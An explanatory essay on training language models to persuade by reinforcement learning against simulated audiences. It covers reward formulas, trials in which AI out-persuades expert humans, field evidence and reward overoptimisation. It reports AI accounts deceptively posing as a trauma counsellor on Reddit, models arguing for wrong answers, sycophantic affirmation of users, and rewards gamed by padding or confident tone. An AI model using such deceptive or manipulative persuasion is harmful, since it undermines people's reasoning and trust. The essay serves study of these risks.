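# Training AI persuaders by reinforcement learning on simulated audiences

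## The question and how the training works

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its output depends on billions of numerical settings, called weights, which developers adjust to change its behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), one way of doing this, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the weights are adjusted to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. Games and mathematics suit this method because a program can check who won or whether an answer is right. A program can't check persuasion this way because an argument's success depends on how it affected someone's thinking, and asking thousands of people is slow.

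Developers can get round this by replacing the people with a second model. The persuader writes a message, a simulated audience (any model whose responses stand in for people's) reacts, and the reaction determines the reward. A persuader can practise this way in far more conversations than a person could hold in a lifetime. The question is whether that practice could make it better than any human at some narrow task, such as shifting a stranger's opinion of a tax in a ten-minute text chat.

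Daniel Kokotajlo raised the worry before the experiments were run. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he described six kinds of tool, including a chatbot that a company first optimises to keep millions of users talking and then retrains to push a view. He argued that AI could become much more persuasive by using more data. Many strategies work only after much refinement on a particular kind of target, and a system with access to millions of conversations would get enough attempts to refine them, which people never do. Kokotajlo labelled all this speculation, and expected progress to be slow and defences to improve alongside it.

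Beth Barnes discussed the risk in a 2021 essay. Part of the concern is practical, because persuasive exchanges are short, feedback is plentiful, and it is much easier to ask people whether an argument convinced them than to find out whether it was correct. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Lee (2023) reported the remark for Fox News the following week in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. In a 2025 podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

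### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure an effect

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts any influence meant to change what a person believes or does as persuasion. Researchers usually measure it by asking the same question twice. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with a language model. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation.

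Suppose the people who talked to the model finish at an average of 61 and the control group finishes at 52. The persuasive effect is 9 percentage points (pp). Subtracting the control group's average accounts for the drift in people's answers when they are asked twice, whatever happens in between. The result is an average, so 9 pp might mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. It does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with an AI about something non-political, so the subtraction also removes any effect of simply talking to an AI.

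Persuasion in this sense includes manipulation as well as rational persuasion. In Akbulut and colleagues' scheme, rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine, while manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly removes options, and nudging, which rearranges how options appear, don't count as persuasion here. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that supplies facts to help someone make a sound decision about their health with one that uses fear to press them into a harmful decision.

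Most real arguments fall between those two. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) says there may not always be a clear line, since a persuader can select true facts that suit its side. An effect in percentage points doesn't show which kind of persuasion was used, because it measures only how far someone moved. If an honest reply and a dishonest one each move the audience six points, they receive the same reward unless the developer adds a separate penalty.

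### One training loop, step by step

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, to persuade a simulated audience. The audience is played by Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family. Its weights stay fixed, and it is instructed to play a person facing a decision about, for example, healthcare or money. Each character has a reason to resist that is hidden from the persuader: a firm belief, a threatened identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings.

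The persuader writes a message and the character replies. The software then adds a yes-or-no question to a copy of the conversation and reads off the probabilities that the audience model assigns to "yes" and "no". It does this for three questions: whether the character has become more open to the proposal, whether the persuader has understood the character's worries, and whether the persuader's approach is persuasive. The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", which lies between −1 and +1, and the average of the three scores is the belief score, B. The software then discards the copy, so the questions never appear in the conversation that the persuader reads.

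The reward for turn *t* is half the change in that score:

r(t) = [B(t) − B(t−1)] / 2

A message that raises the belief score from −0.2 to +0.4 therefore earns a reward of 0.3. Because the reward depends on the change in the score rather than its final level, the persuader gets no credit for how receptive a character was at the start.

The conversation ends in a decision, which carries its own reward: +3 for full acceptance, +1 for acceptance on a condition, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal. A separate judge model reads the transcript and adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy. The total is

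R = R(end) + λ × [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)]

where λ, set at 0.5, controls how much the turn-by-turn rewards count.

The persuader attempts each scenario four times, and training updates its weights by comparing the rewards. Leaving the judge aside, if the four conversations end in acceptance, conditional acceptance and two failures to decide, the rewards are 3, 1, −1 and −1, which average 0.5. The update makes the persuader's wording in the two conversations above that average more likely and its wording in the two below it less likely. The turn rewards adjust this message by message. They matter most when all four attempts end the same way, because the final decisions then give no reason to favor one attempt over another. A penalty limits how far training moves the persuader from the original model.

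Each update uses 64 conversations, with four attempts at each of 16 scenarios. Two passes through the 1,800 training scenarios take 14,400 conversations, but the persuader reached its best measured acceptance rate by the 60th update, after about 3,840. None of the three questions is about whether the character felt pressured. The design allows such a question, scored with a negative sign, but Liu and colleagues did not use one in these experiments.

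### Selecting and comparing instead

Best-of-k selection does not change the persuader's weights. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, a model that scores outputs, by training a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how much a reply would persuade someone. At each turn the persuader drafted 12 replies (20 in a later study), the reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The gain disappears if the reward model is removed. Selection can also only choose from replies the persuader drafts, whereas RL can, after enough updates, produce messages that the original model would almost never write. This wider range also gives RL more opportunity for overoptimisation, where the score from an imperfect reward keeps rising but the real result does not improve.

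Preference optimisation does change the weights, but without a live audience. The older recipe fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of outputs, then runs RL against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. For a better reply *w* and a worse reply *l*, training reduces

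loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model in training stays to the original. The loss falls when the better reply gains more probability, relative to the original model, than the worse one does.

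*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) applied a close variant to persuasion. It started from arguments that the AI developer Anthropic had tested on people, with ratings from before and after reading. When two arguments for the same claim differed by more than two points in how far they shifted readers, the more persuasive one was labeled the winner and the other the loser. A persuader trained on these fixed pairs never gets to try a new message and see its effect, and that opportunity is the main thing the RL loop adds. Simulation can still inform the pairs, as in *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), which combines preference training with look-ahead simulations of goal-oriented dialogue.

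### Four kinds of simulated audience

When GPT-4o acts as a scorer, it is an attitude predictor: it estimates how persuasive the next reply will be from the conversation so far, but does not talk itself. Building an attitude predictor requires records of people's attitudes before and after real conversations, so researchers must first run a large human study. The range of people, issues and styles of argument in that study limits how good the predictor can be.

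Liu and colleagues use Qwen3-14B in their training loop as a role-playing simulator, which is a general language model that plays a person with a given profile and replies. This kind of simulator needs only a model, a profile and some rules, with no records of persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler one, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that picks one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Role-players are the easiest audience to set up, but nothing in how they are built guarantees that the same arguments persuade them as persuade people. Liu and colleagues present theirs as a tool for controlled training and don't claim that it matches a human.

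In debate training, the audience is a judge, an opponent or both. The judge reads both sides and picks a winner, while the opponent, often another copy of the persuader, tries to beat the persuader. Developers can build a judge from past human verdicts or from questions with known answers, or they can instruct a general model to judge. The persuader is rewarded for winning, so the reward measures which side was more convincing, not how much anyone's views changed.

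An engagement predictor estimates what people will click, like, buy or keep watching. It learns from logs of what people did, which can be enormous. Dalmiere and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues (2024) searched 180 million promotional tweets and found 1.57 million pairs in which the same author posted two similar messages close in time that got very different numbers of likes. No survey of attitudes is nearly that large, but a like is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

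Cost is the most obvious reason to use simulated audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments used 76,977 participants and ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In the 2026 trials, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At that rate, Liu and colleagues' 14,400 training conversations would take 3,360 hours of people's time, or about £40,000 at the £12 an hour that the trials paid their ordinary human persuaders. A large company could afford that once, but it would be harder to pay it again for every change to the reward and to wait for volunteers between updates. A simulator can also be reset to exactly the same state before each of four different pitches, which the comparison within each group of attempts requires and which is impossible with a volunteer. Simulation also removes an ethical limit, since researchers cannot defensibly cause real harm to participants to find out what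 works.

### What would count as superhuman

"Superhuman" could mean better than typical people, better than selected experts, or beyond what any human could do. The 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first two standards in text chat. AI was more persuasive than both the random crowd workers, who represented typical people, and the experts, who were tournament winners, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The third standard is harder to test, because beating everyone in a sample does not show that no human could do better. Kokotajlo's argument that no human can learn from millions of conversations is still the best reason to expect a machine to meet that standard.

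A narrowly superhuman persuader beats the best available humans at a specified task in a specified medium, but need not beat them at anything else. This restriction matters a lot. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships, capturing attention and founding ideologies, and by that definition places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional.

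### Three steps of transfer

Transfer is how much of a gain in persuasiveness remains when the audience changes. A gain from training on a simulated audience has to transfer from that simulator to other simulators, then to people in experiments, and then to people in ordinary life.

Transfer from one simulator to another is the easiest step to check. Liu and colleagues trained their persuader only against Qwen3-14B, where it won full acceptance in 52% of 60 test scenarios. It won full acceptance in 75% against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and 45% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The higher rate against Luna probably reflects how readily that simulator agrees more than the persuader's skill. Comparing the persuader with untrained rivals in front of the same audience is a fairer test, and the persuader beat all three rivals in this comparison every time.

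A persuader that works on several simulators may not work on people. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may share weaknesses that people lack, and a persuader could succeed across simulators by exploiting those weaknesses. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the results transfer to humans, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that tests on simulated users are limited by how realistic the simulation is.

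The last step may lose the most, because participants in an experiment have agreed to sit and read. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that this makes persuasion unusually easy, and that the large effects in studies have not shown up in elections or on social media, where a persuader must first get someone to listen. Liu and colleagues' characters can leave a conversation that stalls, but they all start out in one.

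## How persuasive AI already is, in trials and in ordinary life

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is a set of four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The audience was 6,923 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, who held 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments measured opinions on British policy and the fourth measured donations to charity.

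Software randomly assigned each audience member to talk to an AI or a human, and nobody told them which. People could leave after the second exchange, but a typical conversation about policy lasted six exchanges.

### AI against expert humans

The 132 random crowd workers got no preparation and served as a baseline. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a separate four-round tournament in which 1,154 people spent three weeks trying to persuade 2,634 others, across 9,475 conversations. Only the strongest advanced from each round, and 87 people from roughly the top tenth went on to compete against the AI.

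All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy statements everyone would argue for, then spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every group except the random crowd workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

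| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
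| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved its audience by about 13 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the canvassers and about one and a half times as much as the uncoached debaters. Of the people who opposed a statement at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

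A coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the improvement could be chance. The two leads over debaters in the table aren't directly comparable, because the 4.6 comes from a calculation that pools all three opinion experiments. The debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after it.

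Because a group average could hide one or two exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every crowd worker and debater, counting the coached debaters twice, which gave 318 estimates. The highest, 9.9 pp for a coached debater, was 4 pp below the AI's. Each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations on average, so the estimates were adjusted heavily toward the group averages and could miss a rare exception. Without that adjustment, though, only three people scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

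The researchers used general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with written instructions to argue by supplying information. They did not train any of the models to persuade. Developers have since released newer models, so 13 pp is a somewhat dated starting point for further training. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that training aimed at persuasion mattered more than model size in the large British trials of 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, does not allow the release of most transcripts, partly because someone could train a persuader on conversations labelled with their results.

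### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers tested how much this mattered by adding a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed. Software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the word target every day to correct for earlier overshoots, and the messages averaged 55 words.

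The constrained AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (an estimated difference of 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6) and 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unconstrained AI. The unconstrained AI's entire lead over the coached debaters, its strongest human competitors, therefore depended on writing more, writing faster, or both. The experiment changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated.

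Tying with coached champions at the same message length is still a strong result for a model that nobody had trained for the task. The constrained AI had a small advantage because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. At those averages, it wrote about 350 words per conversation and they wrote about 280. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900.

The chat software also limited the human persuaders in ways that ordinary life would not. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared paragraphs could answer faster and at greater length than these debaters did. That would probably narrow the gap between humans and AI, though the trials did not test it.

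### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. They used software to extract the claims and check them by web search. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The relationship was just as close among the human groups alone, and the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

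People's ratings of their partners fit this account. The constraint on the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only about half as much.

One comparison doesn't fit well with the idea that making more claims is more persuasive. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12, more than twice as many, and was no more persuasive. There is a hint of the same pattern in the wider analysis. With the constrained AI included, humans were 1.4 percentage points more persuasive than AI at a given number of claims, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Perhaps humans chose their claims better, or perhaps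 part of the effect comes from something else that usually accompanies claims.

The number of claims was not randomly assigned, so the correlation doesn't show that more claims cause more persuasion. The conversations with 37 claims also had the longest and fastest messages. If claims do drive persuasion, each one might add a little, or a large number might make a case look strong to someone who isn't weighing the details. Or a persuader who makes 37 claims may be more likely to include the one that a particular person cares about. In that last case, a persuader that learned to find the right argument early would not need to make the rest.

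Accuracy seems to matter little to the audience. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

### From opinions to donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models discussed one of eight British political issues with people, who could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the later trials, Hackenburg and colleagues drew two lessons from that work: an AI's effects on people's opinions and on their behaviour can be uncorrelated, and conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to act. For the donation experiment, they therefore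 instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves.

The trial compared the AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. People who had talked to the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to donate than those who had talked to a canvasser, and among donors, those who had talked to the AI gave 12.9p more.

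Linch objects that the researchers overstate this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real decisions about giving. The money was also a windfall from the researchers. And the AI followed a strategy that earlier work had tested, while the canvassers relied on experience that presumably came mostly from spoken conversations. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale, but it is much harder to get someone to agree to a monthly direct debit.

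### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the audience, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments re-rated the statements they had discussed five to ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp immediately after the conversation to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero and left the AI 1.5 pp ahead. In the donation experiment, people got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

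About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions therefore remained. That is small, but it is some evidence against the theory that people had only given the answers the researchers seemed to want. With just two measurements, it is impossible to tell whether most of the loss came in the first week or gradually over the following months, which would matter a great deal to a political campaign.

Other studies with shorter follow-ups found more persistence. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations, such as those daily chatbot users have, would sustain or strengthen an effect.

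### Why other comparisons find a smaller lead

An earlier experiment measured persuasion by people's quiz answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (an update of a paper first known under Philipp Schoenegger's name), Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for winning them over. On each of ten two-choice questions, the persuader had to argue for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did.

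Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for a right one (88.6% against 85.1%), where there was little room to improve. The lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It began at about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each further question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Training that rewards a persuader one conversation at a time gives it no incentive to avoid this loss of trust, because the effect comes in later conversations.

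A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall, although it was better at misleading people. That comparison is weaker because its human persuaders came from the earlier experiment. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive partly because it sounded more confident, using words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the humans did. That does not explain the 2026 trials, where the AI used such words less often than the humans and still outperformed them.

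*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. The pooled Hedges' *g* was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' *g* is the AI's average result minus the humans', divided by the spread of individual results and corrected for small samples. For comparison, Claude's 7.6-point lead in the quiz is about 0.38 of the spread between quiz takers.

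Much of the gap between this average and the 2026 result comes from the studies included in the average. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, the AI wrote a single message and never saw a reply. Two measured only how effective a message seemed. According to Simon, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message in the 2025 British trials, so an average based largely on single messages will understate what a chatbot can do. Limiting the AI to one message also removes most of the advantage in speed and volume that decided the 2026 trials.

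Tadepalli reads the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues as showing that language model, format and topic explain most of the variation between studies. Those factors account for 82% of it in one analysis, but that analysis estimates six quantities from 12 data points. It also ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 once the other factors are held constant, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their statistical model may be fitting noise.

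The topic may matter as much as the persuader. Scientific American reported on an experiment in which more than 2,000 American adults talked to an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Preferences moved by only a couple of points out of 100. That was still more than the researchers would expect from a campaign advertisement, and many participants still felt the influence a month later. Most voters have probably thought harder about a presidential candidate than about a policy a researcher has just shown them.

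### Outside the experiments

Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found very little, although such effects should be visible in politics by now if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Similarly, none of the five influence operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained traction with real audiences.

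Little of this evidence bears directly on conversation. AI-generated advertisements are one-way messages, and polling errors have too many possible causes to isolate the effect of one technology. Text-message canvassing more closely resembles the trials. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that text voters using chatbots, each able to hold thousands of conversations a day. The bots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

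Few voters reply to texts from AI campaign assistants. In the 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters on behalf of Chris Taylor's supporters, and Wisconsin Public Radio reported that just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. Two companies selling such a service told CMOtech, a trade publication, that nearly 71,000 texts in another campaign drew a 2% response. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% responded and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three people in every thousand texted. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the texting industry doubt AI can make campaign texts work when voters find them annoying.

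These counts come from campaigns and vendors and have no comparison group, so they measure whether people accept a conversation, not how it affects them. For a rough calculation, suppose that everyone who replied in Wisconsin moved by the full 13 points seen in the trials. Averaged over the 1.1 million people who got a text, the shift would be about 0.12 points, far too small for any poll to detect. We would therefore expect no visible swing even if the AI were as persuasive outside the laboratory as in it. Tadepalli's evidence shows convincingly that campaigns can't get people to listen, but not how those people would have responded if they had.

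Simon makes a similar argument about attention, and campaign costs support it. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that winning over one voter, including the expense of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by conventional campaigning. Generating a chatbot's words costs almost nothing, so most of the AI figure is presumably the cost of getting people's attention, which a more persuasive model does little to reduce.

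Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The 2026 trials only partly support this. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who began by disagreeing with the statement (8.7 percentage points) than among those who leaned towards it (3.7 points), though those who leaned towards it had less room to move. But people can disagree with a statement without holding a strong view, and the small shifts in candidate preference fit Tadepalli's account better.

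Fading can explain why a conversation in spring would have little effect on a November election. But some of the Wisconsin messages were sent in the last days before the vote, too late for fading to explain why they had no effect. Low response rates are the better explanation for those.

The remaining possibility is that effective persuasion goes unnoticed. Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. Anonymous accounts run by GPT-4o changed people's minds at a rate that put them around the 98th percentile of the forum's users. Some of them lied freely, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. Of these cases, this is the closest to a field trial. But the forum's users had come looking for arguments, so the result supports the view that the main obstacle elsewhere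 is getting people's attention.

Reports of failed influence operations are also biased, because they cover only the operations that someone caught. Some undetected operations may have succeeded, but a large hidden effect on national opinion would be hard to reconcile with the election results.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to a chatbot every week, some of them about politics, and nobody has to win their attention first. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's advice affects a decision when the chatbot has no instructions to persuade. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to GPT-5.5, to another person or to nobody. They rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human's. Yet the average donation was £25.80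 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be chance.

Most of the AI advisers (87%) affirmed what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. When the AI advisers suggested a sum, it averaged about £37, close to what the human advisers suggested. When asked directly how it would split the money, the same model gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. So a widely used assistant doesn't automatically push people towards its own answer. The result also suggests that a simulated audience that reports how convincing a message sounds may be a poor guide to what people will do.

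### Which standards AI has met

General-purpose AI is more persuasive than typical people in live text conversation. The 2026 trials leave little doubt about this for policy opinions, and the quiz experiment, which used an older model, suggests it is also true for factual questions.

In text conversations, AI has also beaten selected experts at changing strangers' opinions on policy and at raising very small donations. By the narrow definition, which requires only beating the best available humans at a specified task, this is already a superhuman persuader. "Best available" is an important qualification, because the trials did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and nobody in them was talking to a friend, a patient or a constituent. They also did not test speech or meetings in person, where an AI could not send 300 words in a second and a human's standing and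 rapport may count for more.

Whether AI can persuade better than any human could is harder to judge. In unrestricted live chat it may, simply because no person can type as fast. At equal speed and length it only matched coached debaters, so that result is no sign of skill beyond human reach. To show such skill, a model trained on simulated audiences would have to change people's views more with the same number of words, or persuade them in settings where writing more doesn't help.

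## What theory says about optimising against an imperfect model of an audience

Training on a simulated audience helps only to the extent that the simulator's responses match people's. Theory gives some idea of how much a mismatch reduces the benefit. The easiest case to analyse is best-of-k selection, where the persuader writes several drafts and sends the one that scores highest.

### Picking the best of several drafts

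Suppose the true effects of a persuader's possible drafts on people have a standard deviation of *s* percentage points, and the simulator's scores have a correlation of *r* with those effects. If both follow a normal distribution, a draft that scores *z* standard deviations above the mean has a true effect that is, on average, *r* × *s* × *z* points above the mean.

With N drafts, the top score lies on average at the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. Sending the top scorer instead of a random draft therefore gains

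gain = r × s × E[max of N standard normals]

The table uses illustrative, not measured, values of *s* = 2 pp and *r* = 0.3, and compares the result with that of a perfect simulator.

| Drafts (N) | Expected maximum | Gain with r = 0.3 (pp) | Gain with a perfect simulator (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.9 | 9.7 |

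Extra drafts soon add little. Going from 12 drafts to 1,000 takes 83 times as much writing but only doubles the gain, because the expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N. Accuracy helps far more. A perfect simulator choosing among 12 drafts beats the weak one choosing among a million. The spread *s* matters as much as *r*, so a persuader whose drafts all make the same case in different words will gain little from any simulator.

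The winning draft's score also overstates its true effect. If a score is the true effect plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.3 between them means that noise makes up 91% of the variance in scores. The best-scoring of 12 drafts would then score about 10.9 pp above average but be only 1.0 pp better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule that the true gain equals the apparent gain multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from true effects.

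The selection formula assumes a fixed set of drafts, but RL changes them. After each update, the persuader writes more messages like the ones that scored well, so the next round of selection starts from a higher average. If each round added 1 pp and nothing else changed, ten rounds would add 10 pp. But *r* changes too. The correlation of 0.3 describes messages that the original model tends to write, so it applies less as training moves the persuader away from them.

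### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Researchers measure how far training has moved a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original:

KL = Σ π(x) × log[ π(x) / π₀(x) ]

The sum runs over every possible reply *x*, where π(x) is the reply's probability under the trained model and π₀(x) is its probability under the original. KL is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to replies that the original would rarely give. For selection among N drafts, KL equals log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.6 for 12 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

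Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments tracked what happens to real quality as KL grows. Human judgements of every output would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion weights took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and much smaller reward models learned to imitate it from most of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised GPT-3 models against the small imitators while recording the score from the large one. With *d* for the square root of KL, two curves fitted the true reward R:

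best-of-k selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how fast the true reward climbs at first, and β sets how fast the imitator's faults reduce it. Both depend on the imitator's size and training data. The selection curve was fairly reliable. Gao and colleagues chose it using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

Random noise in the scores can slow improvement but can't make the true reward fall. The true reward falls only if its link to the score weakens or reverses as outputs move away from the imitator's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the optimised model will keep padding its answers long after padding has stopped helping. A predictor of persuasion could make the same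 mistake with claim density, learning from real conversations that more claims go with bigger shifts in opinion and then giving high scores to a list of 200 claims that no one would finish reading.

Optimising against an imperfect model of an audience can make a persuader less effective than it was before training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and an irrelevant feature, and gives an example in which optimising a reward that looked predictive lowers the true acceptance rate. Some invented numbers show how. Message A persuades 60% of people, and message B persuades 50% but has a confident tone that the simulator rewards. If the score is 80% true persuasiveness and 20% tone, with tone counted as 0 for A and 1 for B, then A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.60. A persuader that used to send each message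 half the time learns to send only B, and its success rate drops from 55% to 50%.

Under Gao and colleagues' curves, selection loses all of its gain at twice the value of *d* where the true reward peaked, and RL loses it at about 2.7 times that value. In practice, RL is much easier to overdo. If selection peaks at 1,000 drafts, erasing the gain would take about 50 billion. In RL without a KL penalty, *d* grows roughly in line with the number of training steps, so training for about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would erase the gain. However, RL reached a higher peak than selection did.

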